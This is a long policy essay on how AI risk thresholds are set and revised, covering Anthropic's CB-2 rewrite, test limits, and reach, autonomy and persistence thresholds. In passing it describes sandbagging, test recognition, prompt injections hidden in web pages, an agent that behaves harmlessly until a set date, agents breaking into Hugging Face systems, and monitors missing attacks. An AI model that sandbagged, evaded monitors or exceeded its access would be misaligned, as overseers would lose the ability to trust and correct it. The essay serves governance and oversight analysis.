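Anthropic's second weapons threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons rather than known ones. An early form, from March 2025, applied to models that could substantially help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

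About six weeks later, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Mythos Preview that, under "a very literal reading" of the policy, this model and many others already gave such people significant help by making them more productive in general. Anthropic said it had instead meant to identify a major step change, like having a world-leading expert constantly available. Mythos Preview fell short of that standard, and Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording.

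The evidence for Anthropic's interpretation was reasonably good. Experts found the model strong at combining published research but weak at anything new. It overcomplicated experimental designs and struggled to tell feasible plans from infeasible ones. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used it to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to nearly match leading specialists in a test of designing biological sequences.

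The revision took effect on 26 May. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to enable this team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison doesn't shift as ordinary models improve.

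Anthropic (2026) said it changed the wording to track "the threat model of concern" more closely. The new wording is stricter in one respect, since a weapon only as destructive as COVID-19 is now enough to meet the threshold. But it requires much more of the model, which has to replace a rare specialist rather than just help a team significantly.

In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, its next major model, did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February wording. The rewrite probably changed the verdict, although Anthropic could still have argued that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

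The practical stakes were smaller than this suggests. Both before and after the rewrite, Anthropic planned to respond to CB-2 by extending its existing protections to more kinds of request and advising policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its policy also recommends much stronger security, but only for the industry as a whole. Crossing the threshold would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, though wider filters would presumably have blocked more requests about legitimate biology.

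Anthropic was right to replace the February wording, because a threshold that many existing models already meet doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. Still, Anthropic rewrote its own rule after finding that its own model met it, and the new text may be too narrow. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to focus mainly on the scenario in which scarce expertise stops being a barrier, but worries about considering only that scenario. For example, a model that made a hundred mediocre teams somewhat more likely to succeed might never replace a top specialist.

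### Where the tests fail

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and competent people disagree about what the tests show. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it.

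METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the threshold for AI research, though the judgement was close. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

These disagreements are less damaging than they look, because both organisations still considered the risk from the July models low. A company can also make the duty apply from an earlier, less disputed point. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an older threshold for AI research. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the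 threshold.

Test results are also only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to design a working virus may still be able to, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Anthropic admitted in April that it had found, late in testing Mythos Preview, oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model.

An outside review of the September verdict, *Review of the CB risk determination*, describes an RNA sequence design test in which Mythos 5.1 had about $50 worth of computing, while the human participants had up to three hours of work that would cost $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They agree with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2, but recommend giving it a larger budget and reporting how its score changes as the budget grows.

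The usual remedy is a safety margin, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support one.

Models can also recognise tests. A model that knows it is being examined for dangerous skills might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research area and is still developing evaluations for it. In August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks this undermines assessments of a model's alignment far more than Anthropic acknowledges, especially if the model is dangerous.

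Capability tests are somewhat better protected, because developers can train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can and compare its scores with the original's. This works only if the training stops the model from underperforming. If it doesn't, the copy's low scores would look much like a real lack of ability.

The last problem is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, which left the company relying on noisy trends and the opinions of experts and staff. For Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers believe fewer than ten experts may have been involved, with only three assessing chemical weapons. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no independent organisation checked the evidence on weapons before release, although outsiders did examine other risks.

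Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. They recommend that organisations outside the AI companies run tests with secret question sets and new questions every month. New questions would help test knowledge and programming, but they would help less with a threshold like CB-2, which depends on whether a team could carry out a long project that nobody can safely attempt as a test.

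### Thresholds that companies can move

The strongest objection to company thresholds is that a company can change them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to hold the company to its public mission. Regulators have no vote on these changes, and the same two executives also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

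Anthropic has changed its commitments as well as the wording of its thresholds. Its 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

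GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still promises at least its existing level of protection at both weapons thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

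There is a good case for letting thresholds change. Anthropic's original 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. If a legislature had written the 2023 policy into law, developers might still be spending money on the wrong precaution. Mowshowitz adds that nobody will dare to write a strict rule that can never be loosened.

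But Mowshowitz also argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since commitments made in advance are supposed to prevent that kind of reasoning. Companies should need especially strong reasons to change a rule when a model is about to cross it. This seems right, and companies could still revise their thresholds. They could apply a looser threshold only to models they have not yet tested, or publish their verdict under both the old and new wording. If Anthropic had published both verdicts for Mythos 5, readers would have known whether the May rewrite changed the verdict.

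California already requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it difficult for a company to change its framework unnoticed, but doesn't stop it from weakening its thresholds.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive now goes further (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in companies, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow the pace at the frontier. If such a law set minimum thresholds and let companies adopt only stricter ones, it would answer the objection, and a regulator could still revise the minimum.

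In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. A voluntary pause can be the right decision, but the company can end it without anyone else's agreement.

Capability thresholds also don't account for how a model is used, and better tests would not change that. The same model is classified the same way whether it answers questions in a classroom or runs a company's servers. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is already an exception. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI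 companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors. A model could cross this threshold without gaining new capabilities if its developer gave it access to more of the company's systems.

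## Thresholds set by what a system can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings about AGI often confuse capability with power. In their AI Snake Oil essay, capability is the AI system's own ability to solve a given task correctly. Power is the ability to change the world around the system, and it depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. A model may be able to fill in a bank transfer correctly, but it has no power over anyone's money until somebody gives it access to an account.

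Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the description of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. But it also includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which a system can do only if suppliers, laboratories and staff cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes. They expect companies to have strong business reasons for doing so, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary. Regulation will sometimes be necessary because giving an agent too much access often harms people outside the company that gave it. If a shop's AI assistant leaks a customer's address to a stalker, most of the harm falls on the customer.

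### From reading files to operating machines

Some kinds of reach are much more dangerous than others. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covers most of the distinctions a rule would need in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations that use agents.

Reading private data is at the lower end of the scale of access. An agent that can only read customer files can still leak them, though it can't damage them. The risk is higher if the agent has a lasting memory, because it may carry one customer's details into a conversation with another.

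Access to the open web adds two dangers. The system can take in text written by strangers, including *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for the model to follow. It can also send information out. A system with both private data and web access is therefore riskier than the two permissions would suggest separately, because an attacker can use the web access to steal the data.

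A system that can write to records can change them as well as reveal them. How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the change. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Some changes, such as a contract or a sale, also create obligations that remain after someone corrects the database.

Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, let a system do whatever the account holder can do, including things nobody had in mind when they shared the credentials. IMDA singles out computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would and so don't need a specially built tool for each task.

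Money is harder to recover than a record is to correct, and a system with a budget could also buy other kinds of access by renting computers, paying for data or hiring people. Equipment comes last because a model that misreads a request while controlling a drone or a laboratory robot could injure somebody directly, whereas the same mistake in a chat window produces a bad answer.

This order is only rough. An agent that can read every patient record in a hospital has more dangerous reach than one that can spend $20 on stationery. Reach, like AGI, has no single scale, but each kind has a fairly natural unit, such as the number of records, the amount of money or a list of machines. Legislators can set a separate level for each kind and apply the duty when a system passes any of them, without having to convert patient records into dollars.

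### Gains that do not come from the model

The distinction between capability and power is not always clear, because what a system can do may depend on what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a future system that is superhuman at chess because it can download a chess program, although language models alone are mediocre players at best. Without an internet connection, the system would lose that capability.

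Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such effects are making it less useful to regulate models alone. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model, and describe three main sources.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for example to reason longer or make several attempts. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This evidence is solid but limited to benchmarks. Goemans and colleagues accept that extra running time can replace training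 only up to a point.

*Systems gain* comes from the software around a model, including tools, elaborate prompts and programs that coordinate several agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Outside groups have since built their own systems for finding flaws. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another example is Astra, which scored very differently on the same puzzle games under two set-ups.

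*Asset gain* comes from resources that the model's developer and testers lack, such as classified data, a government's weapons expertise or specialised hardware. The evidence for it is thinner. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. If that held for a model trained with 10^23 operations, it would perform the relevant tasks like a model at the 10^26 threshold in US rules, and no compute threshold would reflect the change. But specialised data is not necessarily secret, and Goemans and colleagues admit that asset gains are very hard to estimate because so few people can test them.

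A reach threshold would cover only some of these gains. Tools, restricted data and hardware count as reach because a system can use them. A better prompt does not count, since it gives the system access to nothing new. Extra computing power counts only if the rule treats it as a resource. That seems sensible, because a system that can rent a thousand servers has more reach than one confined to a laptop.

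One objection to the paper is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier, so perhaps regulators should keep focusing on those models. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best systems don't improve, cheap enhancements let many more people reach a dangerous level. Both points seem right, and together they favour keeping rules for developers while adding some for the people who build on their models. This division suits a company like Google DeepMind because it moves some responsibility to its customers, but customers know things that a developer can't, including which databases and accounts they have connected.

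### Tools and permissions in existing rules

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still poses systemic risk. One criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations, includes the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. In the next criterion, "reach" means the size of a model's market. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there can use it.

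The annex falls well short of a reach threshold. It doesn't specify which tools matter or how many are too many. It treats access as evidence about the model, and any resulting duties fall on the model's developer. If a retailer connects the model to its payment system, the annex gives the retailer no duties.

The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), separates ability from access more clearly. Its list of capabilities includes using tools and controlling physical systems. Another list covers further sources of risk, including *access* to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. Companies that sign the code have to consider both lists when they identify risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than companies' existing practice.

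Under one provision of the code, new access can change what a signatory has to do. The provision lets companies skip some outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe" to one whose risks are already acceptable. A model doesn't qualify if the company knows of a difference in access that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. So a developer that gave an already assessed model control of a power station would probably lose the exemption for that version, even if its test scores were identical.

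Singapore's guidance addresses the organisations that grant the access. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. IMDA also recommends against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can answer customers and debug code, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. This recommendation is very close to a reach threshold, although ignoring it carries no penalty.

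Dayos, a Singaporean business software firm described in the guidance, already applies a similar rule to the agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

- For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
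- For about 30 per cent, such as repairing a failed connection between programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and changes to permissions.

The same model works under all three sets of conditions, so Dayos clearly doesn't think the model's capability alone determines how much checking it needs. Dayos can change these limits itself, and intends to reconsider the last one as safeguards improve. A legal threshold would stop a company from loosening its limits just because the checks had become inconvenient.

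### A customer-service assistant, one update at a time

A post on Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology platform, describes a customer-support assistant that starts by drafting replies for an employee to send. Later updates let it read customers' histories, change their records and issue refunds. Its name and official purpose stay the same.

Suppose an online shop goes through a similar series of updates, and that its assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day.

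| Update | New permission | Kind of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies from the shop's public help pages | Published text only |
| 2 | Read customers' names, addresses and orders | Private data |
| 3 | Look up parcels and products online | Open web |
| 4 | Change delivery addresses and order notes | Writing to records |
| 5 | Log in to the courier's booking system | Credentials |
| 6 | Refund up to $10 per conversation | Money |
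| 7 | Refund up to $25 per conversation | Money |

Suppose the law requires an outside audit of any system that can pay out more than $100,000 a day. At update 6, the assistant could pay out at most 5,000 × $10, or $50,000, a day. At update 7, the maximum is 5,000 × $25, or $125,000, which crosses the threshold. A manager may have made that change in a few seconds to shorten the queue. An employee with the same $25 limit who handled 50 conversations a day could pay out at most $1,250, so a limit that is sensible for a person can be too high for software.

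The model is the same at update 7 as at update 1, so both versions would fall on the same side of any compute, capability or AGI threshold. Lighter duties could start before update 7. Update 3 would be a good point to require a test for leaks, because the assistant then has both private data and a way to send it out.

A threshold based only on reach can miss an increase in capability. Suppose that at update 8 the shop replaces the model with a much more capable one and leaves every permission alone. The system's reach would stay the same, but the new model might find uses for the courier login that the old one could never have worked out. A regulator would therefore also need to know which model the shop was using. Separately, more capable systems may get around the limits on their access.

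### How a regulator could measure reach

The simplest instrument is a permission inventory, which would list the accounts and databases each AI system can use, whether it can change them or only read them, how much it can spend, and which equipment it controls. Well-run organisations should have much of this information already. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tying it to a responsible person or department, and issuing all identities and permissions from one central system. Some of the information exists before the system does anything, because somebody must first set up an account or a spending limit.

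An inventory should record what a system can technically do, regardless of its instructions. If an agent has a working password for the payroll database, it can still get in after being told to stay out. IMDA likewise prefers blocking a tool with access controls over prompting the agent not to use it.

Computer-use agents are harder to inventory. Listing "web browser" as a single tool reveals almost nothing, since a browser logged in to the company's bank can make payments. For these agents, the inventory has to list accounts rather than tools. Agents that call on other agents cause a similar problem. If the shop's assistant can instruct an accounting agent to pay invoices, its reach includes whatever the accounting agent will do on request. IMDA acknowledges that present identity systems work badly when an agent creates further agents, or acts for several people with different permissions.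 Inventories will therefore be least reliable for the most complicated systems, which are often the ones regulators most need to understand.

An auditor can check an inventory against logs of the tools a system called and the data it opened, looking for actions that should be impossible according to the inventory. But logs only show what a system has done, and one that has never used its access to a bank account could still empty it. The auditor can test the limits directly by having the agent attempt something forbidden, such as a $26 refund, in a copy of the shop's software.

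Regulators can also track the tools available to AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public collections for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting models to other software. The study sorts them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the model). Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools did things of medium importance, such as editing files, but some made financial transactions. The study uses these financial tools to show how a government could monitor risky tools.

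Tracking the tools in public collections is cheap and needs no company's cooperation. A financial regulator can use it to spot that payment tools are multiplying, for example. But public collections don't show who has connected a tool to which bank account, and they leave out tools that companies build for themselves. Regulators can use them to decide where to look, but would still need inventories to decide whether a particular system had crossed a threshold.

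### Thousands of deployers

One advantage of regulating developers is that there are few of them. In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A reach threshold could apply to any business that gave an agent a bank account. Goemans and colleagues concede that the number and variety of these businesses are a serious difficulty, and that it will be hard to pick out the ones that matter.

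However, the number of businesses above a reach threshold depends on where legislators set it. Most agents read documents, answer questions or edit files that somebody can restore, and legislators can set the threshold high enough to exempt them all. Governments also supervise many businesses in other fields without regularly inspecting each one. A reach threshold could work much like the sales test in US labour law, with businesses assessing themselves and inspectors checking a sample.

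Self-assessment can fail badly, as New York's experience of "null compliance" showed. Regulators would be more likely to catch companies that don't declare their systems if they also collected information from the organisations that grant access. For example, payment companies issue the keys that let software move money. If they had to ask whether an agent would use a key, and report agents' keys with high limits, a regulator could compare those reports with businesses' own declarations. The regulators of banks, hospitals and power grids could do many of the inspections, because they already know which permissions are dangerous in their fields.

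Goemans and colleagues also consider monitoring through cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many agents run on. Providers could check customers' identities or look for unusual patterns of computing. But this conflicts with privacy rules, and misuse may not look unusual enough to detect. Checking a shop's payment account is a much more promising way to find out whether its refund assistant has too much power.

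A reach threshold would not stop deliberate attackers. The group that built an attack system around Claude Code, for example, would not have submitted a permission inventory. Against such attackers, governments have to rely mostly on safeguards in the model and the security of the systems under attack, so the case for capability thresholds remains strong. A reach threshold is meant for the much larger number of organisations that want to obey the law but may give an agent too much access through haste or inattention.

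### Permissions that grow unnoticed

Those organisations might not know they had crossed the threshold. At the shop, one team may have added the web search, another the courier login, and a third the refunds, each for a good reason. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for the spread of agents through an organisation without central management. Software suppliers add to the problem when they put new agent features into products that a customer has already approved.

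Reviews should follow changes rather than an annual schedule, because all seven updates could take place between one year's review and the next. If one central system issues every permission, it can add up what each agent can do and block any request that would take the total past a threshold until somebody approves it. The shop manager who typed in $25 would have seen a message saying that the new limit required an audit. The EU applies a similar principle to the uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission says a substantial modification to such a system can require a new assessment, though a shop's refund assistant would not normally be in that class.

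Permissions can also expire. IMDA recommends limiting them to a set period or a single session by default, so that access ends unless someone renews it. Otherwise, permissions tend to last until someone remembers to remove them. The drugmaker MSD has a blunt but effective default for agents that a supplier adds to its software, which may act only within that supplier's products and not across MSD's other systems.

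If every change in access required a review, a team that expected slow approvals might request every permission it could conceivably need on the first day. To discourage this, a rule could use logs to identify permissions an agent has never used and cancel them after, say, 90 days. The rule could also base the developer's or deployer's duties on everything the agent was allowed to do in the meantime, so that asking for too much at the start would trigger the audit sooner.

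## Thresholds set by what a system may start, how long it runs and how it is stopped

Suppose two online shops each let an AI assistant refund up to $25 per conversation. One shop makes an employee approve every refund. The other lets its assistant pay refunds all night and has staff check the totals in the morning. Both assistants have the same access. But if a customer finds a way to trick them, the shop that requires approval will probably lose very little, while the other could lose thousands of dollars.

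How much can happen before a person intervenes depends on what a system may begin by itself (initiation), how long it can carry on between checks (persistence), and how fast somebody can stop it and reverse what it has done (interruptibility). A rule about only one of these would leave gaps. For example, a system that needs permission to start might then run unsupervised for a month.

### Levels of autonomy

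*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a five-level scale of autonomy as part of TGP, a scheme for controlling what agents may do. The right-hand column of the table applies the scale to a shop.

| Level | What the agent may do | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only | Watches conversations |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend or propose actions | Suggests a refund |
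| A2 | Take a consequential action after a person, or an equivalent outside check, approves it | Pays once an employee clicks |
| A3 | Take consequential actions alone, within set limits | Pays up to $25 by itself |
| A4 | Do the same, and pass limited authority to other agents | Tells an accounting agent to pay a supplier |

The step from A2 to A3 matters most because the agent no longer has to wait for people to approve its requests. At A3, only its limits and its own speed constrain it.

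TGP treats autonomy as separate from permission. A permission inventory would show that both shops' assistants can issue refunds, but not how independently they can do so. It would need to give an autonomy level for each permission, rather than one for the whole agent, because companies often allow an agent more independence for some tasks than for others. Dayos, the Singaporean software firm, lets its agent reset passwords alone but makes an engineer approve its repairs.

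*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that can fill in the form for injecting a sample into an instrument. The agent can submit single injections itself if a setting called "Agent execution" is on. Otherwise, a person has to submit them. For a longer series of experiments, a person approves the objective, method, samples, injection volume and budget once. The agent then runs the experiments, analyses the results and repeats failed measurements. It can't approve its own series or exceed the budget.

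These levels don't specify what prompts an agent to act. An A3 assistant that acts only when a customer writes is easier to supervise than one that runs every hour to check for new tasks. A rule on initiation should therefore also record an agent's triggers, such as a person's request, a schedule or an incoming email. Emails need particular care because a stranger can send one. An agent may also interpret a request differently from the user who made it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that someone may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep control of the important decisions.

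An agent's level can also depend on its record. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code that a person applies to merging and deploying code unattended. To reach any level above the lowest, an agent must perform well enough in tests on the relevant class of task, and it loses the level automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This would help with a weakness of thresholds based only on reach, because a new model would keep the old one's independence only if it performed well enough.

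### Regulating by the number of actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes basing regulation on how independently an agent acts. Osogami argues that regulators should limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. The paper mainly concerns agents that could cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe.

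Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, because most of them share the same basic design. But agents get much of their reasoning ability from compute used while they run, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count.

Regulators could instead count the computation used to run a system, but Osogami gives several reasons why this wouldn't work well. Researchers know much less about how this computation affects ability, and the effect varies with the task and the model. Several people may run copies of an agent in parallel without knowing about each other, and more copies raise the chance that one finds a harmful shortcut. It is also unclear where one run ends, since an agent can save its results for another to use later. An agent may also train itself on a solution that took a long search to find, then reproduce it in a single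 step with little computation.

Actions, by contrast, are what affect the world, and an agent's operator can record them. Osogami's basic rule works like this:

- Designers exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a weapon.
- Regulators allow *T* autonomous actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk.
- An agent that reaches its limit has to stop or consult a person.

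A limit on an AI system's actions could count only those with outside effects and leave out internal steps, such as generating a word. Agents that work together would share one limit. A developer or deployer would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit and the safety evidence to a regulator. Osogami offers this as a baseline for further research and has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

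The proposal has a big practical advantage over compute thresholds, because it applies to the agent a business uses, however it was built. It is much weaker as proof of safety. An agent with 50 possible actions has about 10^17 possible sequences of ten, so nobody can test them all. Testers would have to rely on samples, which provide little evidence about rare disasters. If *n* random trials pass without a disaster, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Even this assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the tests, and Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a predetermined date.

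Counting is also easy to manipulate. A developer could write a script that makes a thousand payments and call it one action. Osogami would let developers and deployers define how they count, on the grounds that they want their agents to be useful, but that also gives them a reason to undercount. The regulator should set the definition. Osogami also suggests that the agent could keep the count itself, but the software that runs the agent should do so.

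For less extreme harms, a limit on consecutive actions is worth having if it reduces the possible loss, even without proof that it rules out disaster. A cap of 100 refunds between checks, for example, limits the shop's loss to $2,500.

### How long a system can work

The best-known measure of how much AI can do unaided is METR's *time horizon*. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. In simplified form, the curve is

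P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

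The 27-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to finish it. A model may finish the same task much sooner.

The tasks are also mostly in software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

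The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's measurements to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

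A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for most unsupervised work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives GPT-6 a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59. If the curve kept the same shape, the horizon at 95 per cent reliability would be about five minutes.

Results at work may be even worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on AI performance. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the estimates from a separate index of AI capability, but a large gap is plausible because real projects have unclear goals and missing information.

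### How long a system may run

A time horizon measures ability, so it belongs with capability thresholds, while persistence depends on what a company allows. A model with a 27-hour horizon has little persistence if it answers one question at a time and keeps no record of the conversation. A mediocre agent that runs on a schedule can continue for months, especially if it saves notes and nobody cancels its rented server.

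As an illustration, suppose an agent takes one action a minute, and each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error. If it runs for 27 hours, it takes 27 × 60, or 1,620, actions. The chance of at least one serious error is

1 − 0.999^1620 ≈ 80 per cent.

If a person checks its work every hour, it takes only 60 actions between checks, and the chance of an error in any one interval is

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6 per cent.

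Hourly checks limit how far an error can spread, because a reviewer who catches it has at most an hour's work to undo. They don't make the agent more accurate, so it will still make about 1.6 serious errors on average over the full 27 hours. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. An early check is even more useful in that case.

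The agent's speed matters as much as the time between checks. If it acted every second, it would take 3,600 actions between hourly checks, with a 97 per cent chance of at least one serious error. Huxiu's *欢迎来到AGI时代，但关机键在哪里？* (2026) describes an agent that takes a million actions a day. At the same error rate, it would make a thousand errors daily. A persistence threshold should therefore limit the number or total value of actions between checks, as well as the hours.

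### How much happens before a stop

Scheduled checks are for ordinary mistakes. When something is clearly going wrong, what matters is how quickly people can respond. The number of further actions an agent can take is roughly

exposure = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

The shop's assistant can pay out up to $125,000 a day in refunds, or about $5,200 an hour if conversations arrive evenly. If customers discovered a trick for getting refunds one evening, staff might take eight hours to notice and a manager another half hour to decide what to do. Revoking the assistant's access to the payment account would then take a moment. The shop could lose about $44,000 in those eight and a half hours. A faster off switch would hardly help, because almost all of the delay is in detection. An alarm that went off after an hour would cut the maximum loss to about $7,800.

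After its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI introduced a time limit for responding to alarms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). When a monitoring model raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops if staff are still unsure. However, a thousand agents that each acted once a minute would take 30,000 actions in that half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

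The 30 minutes start only when somebody notices a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Monitors also miss misbehaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. If a monitor misses an agent's misbehaviour, the time to detect it is however long a person takes to notice the damage.

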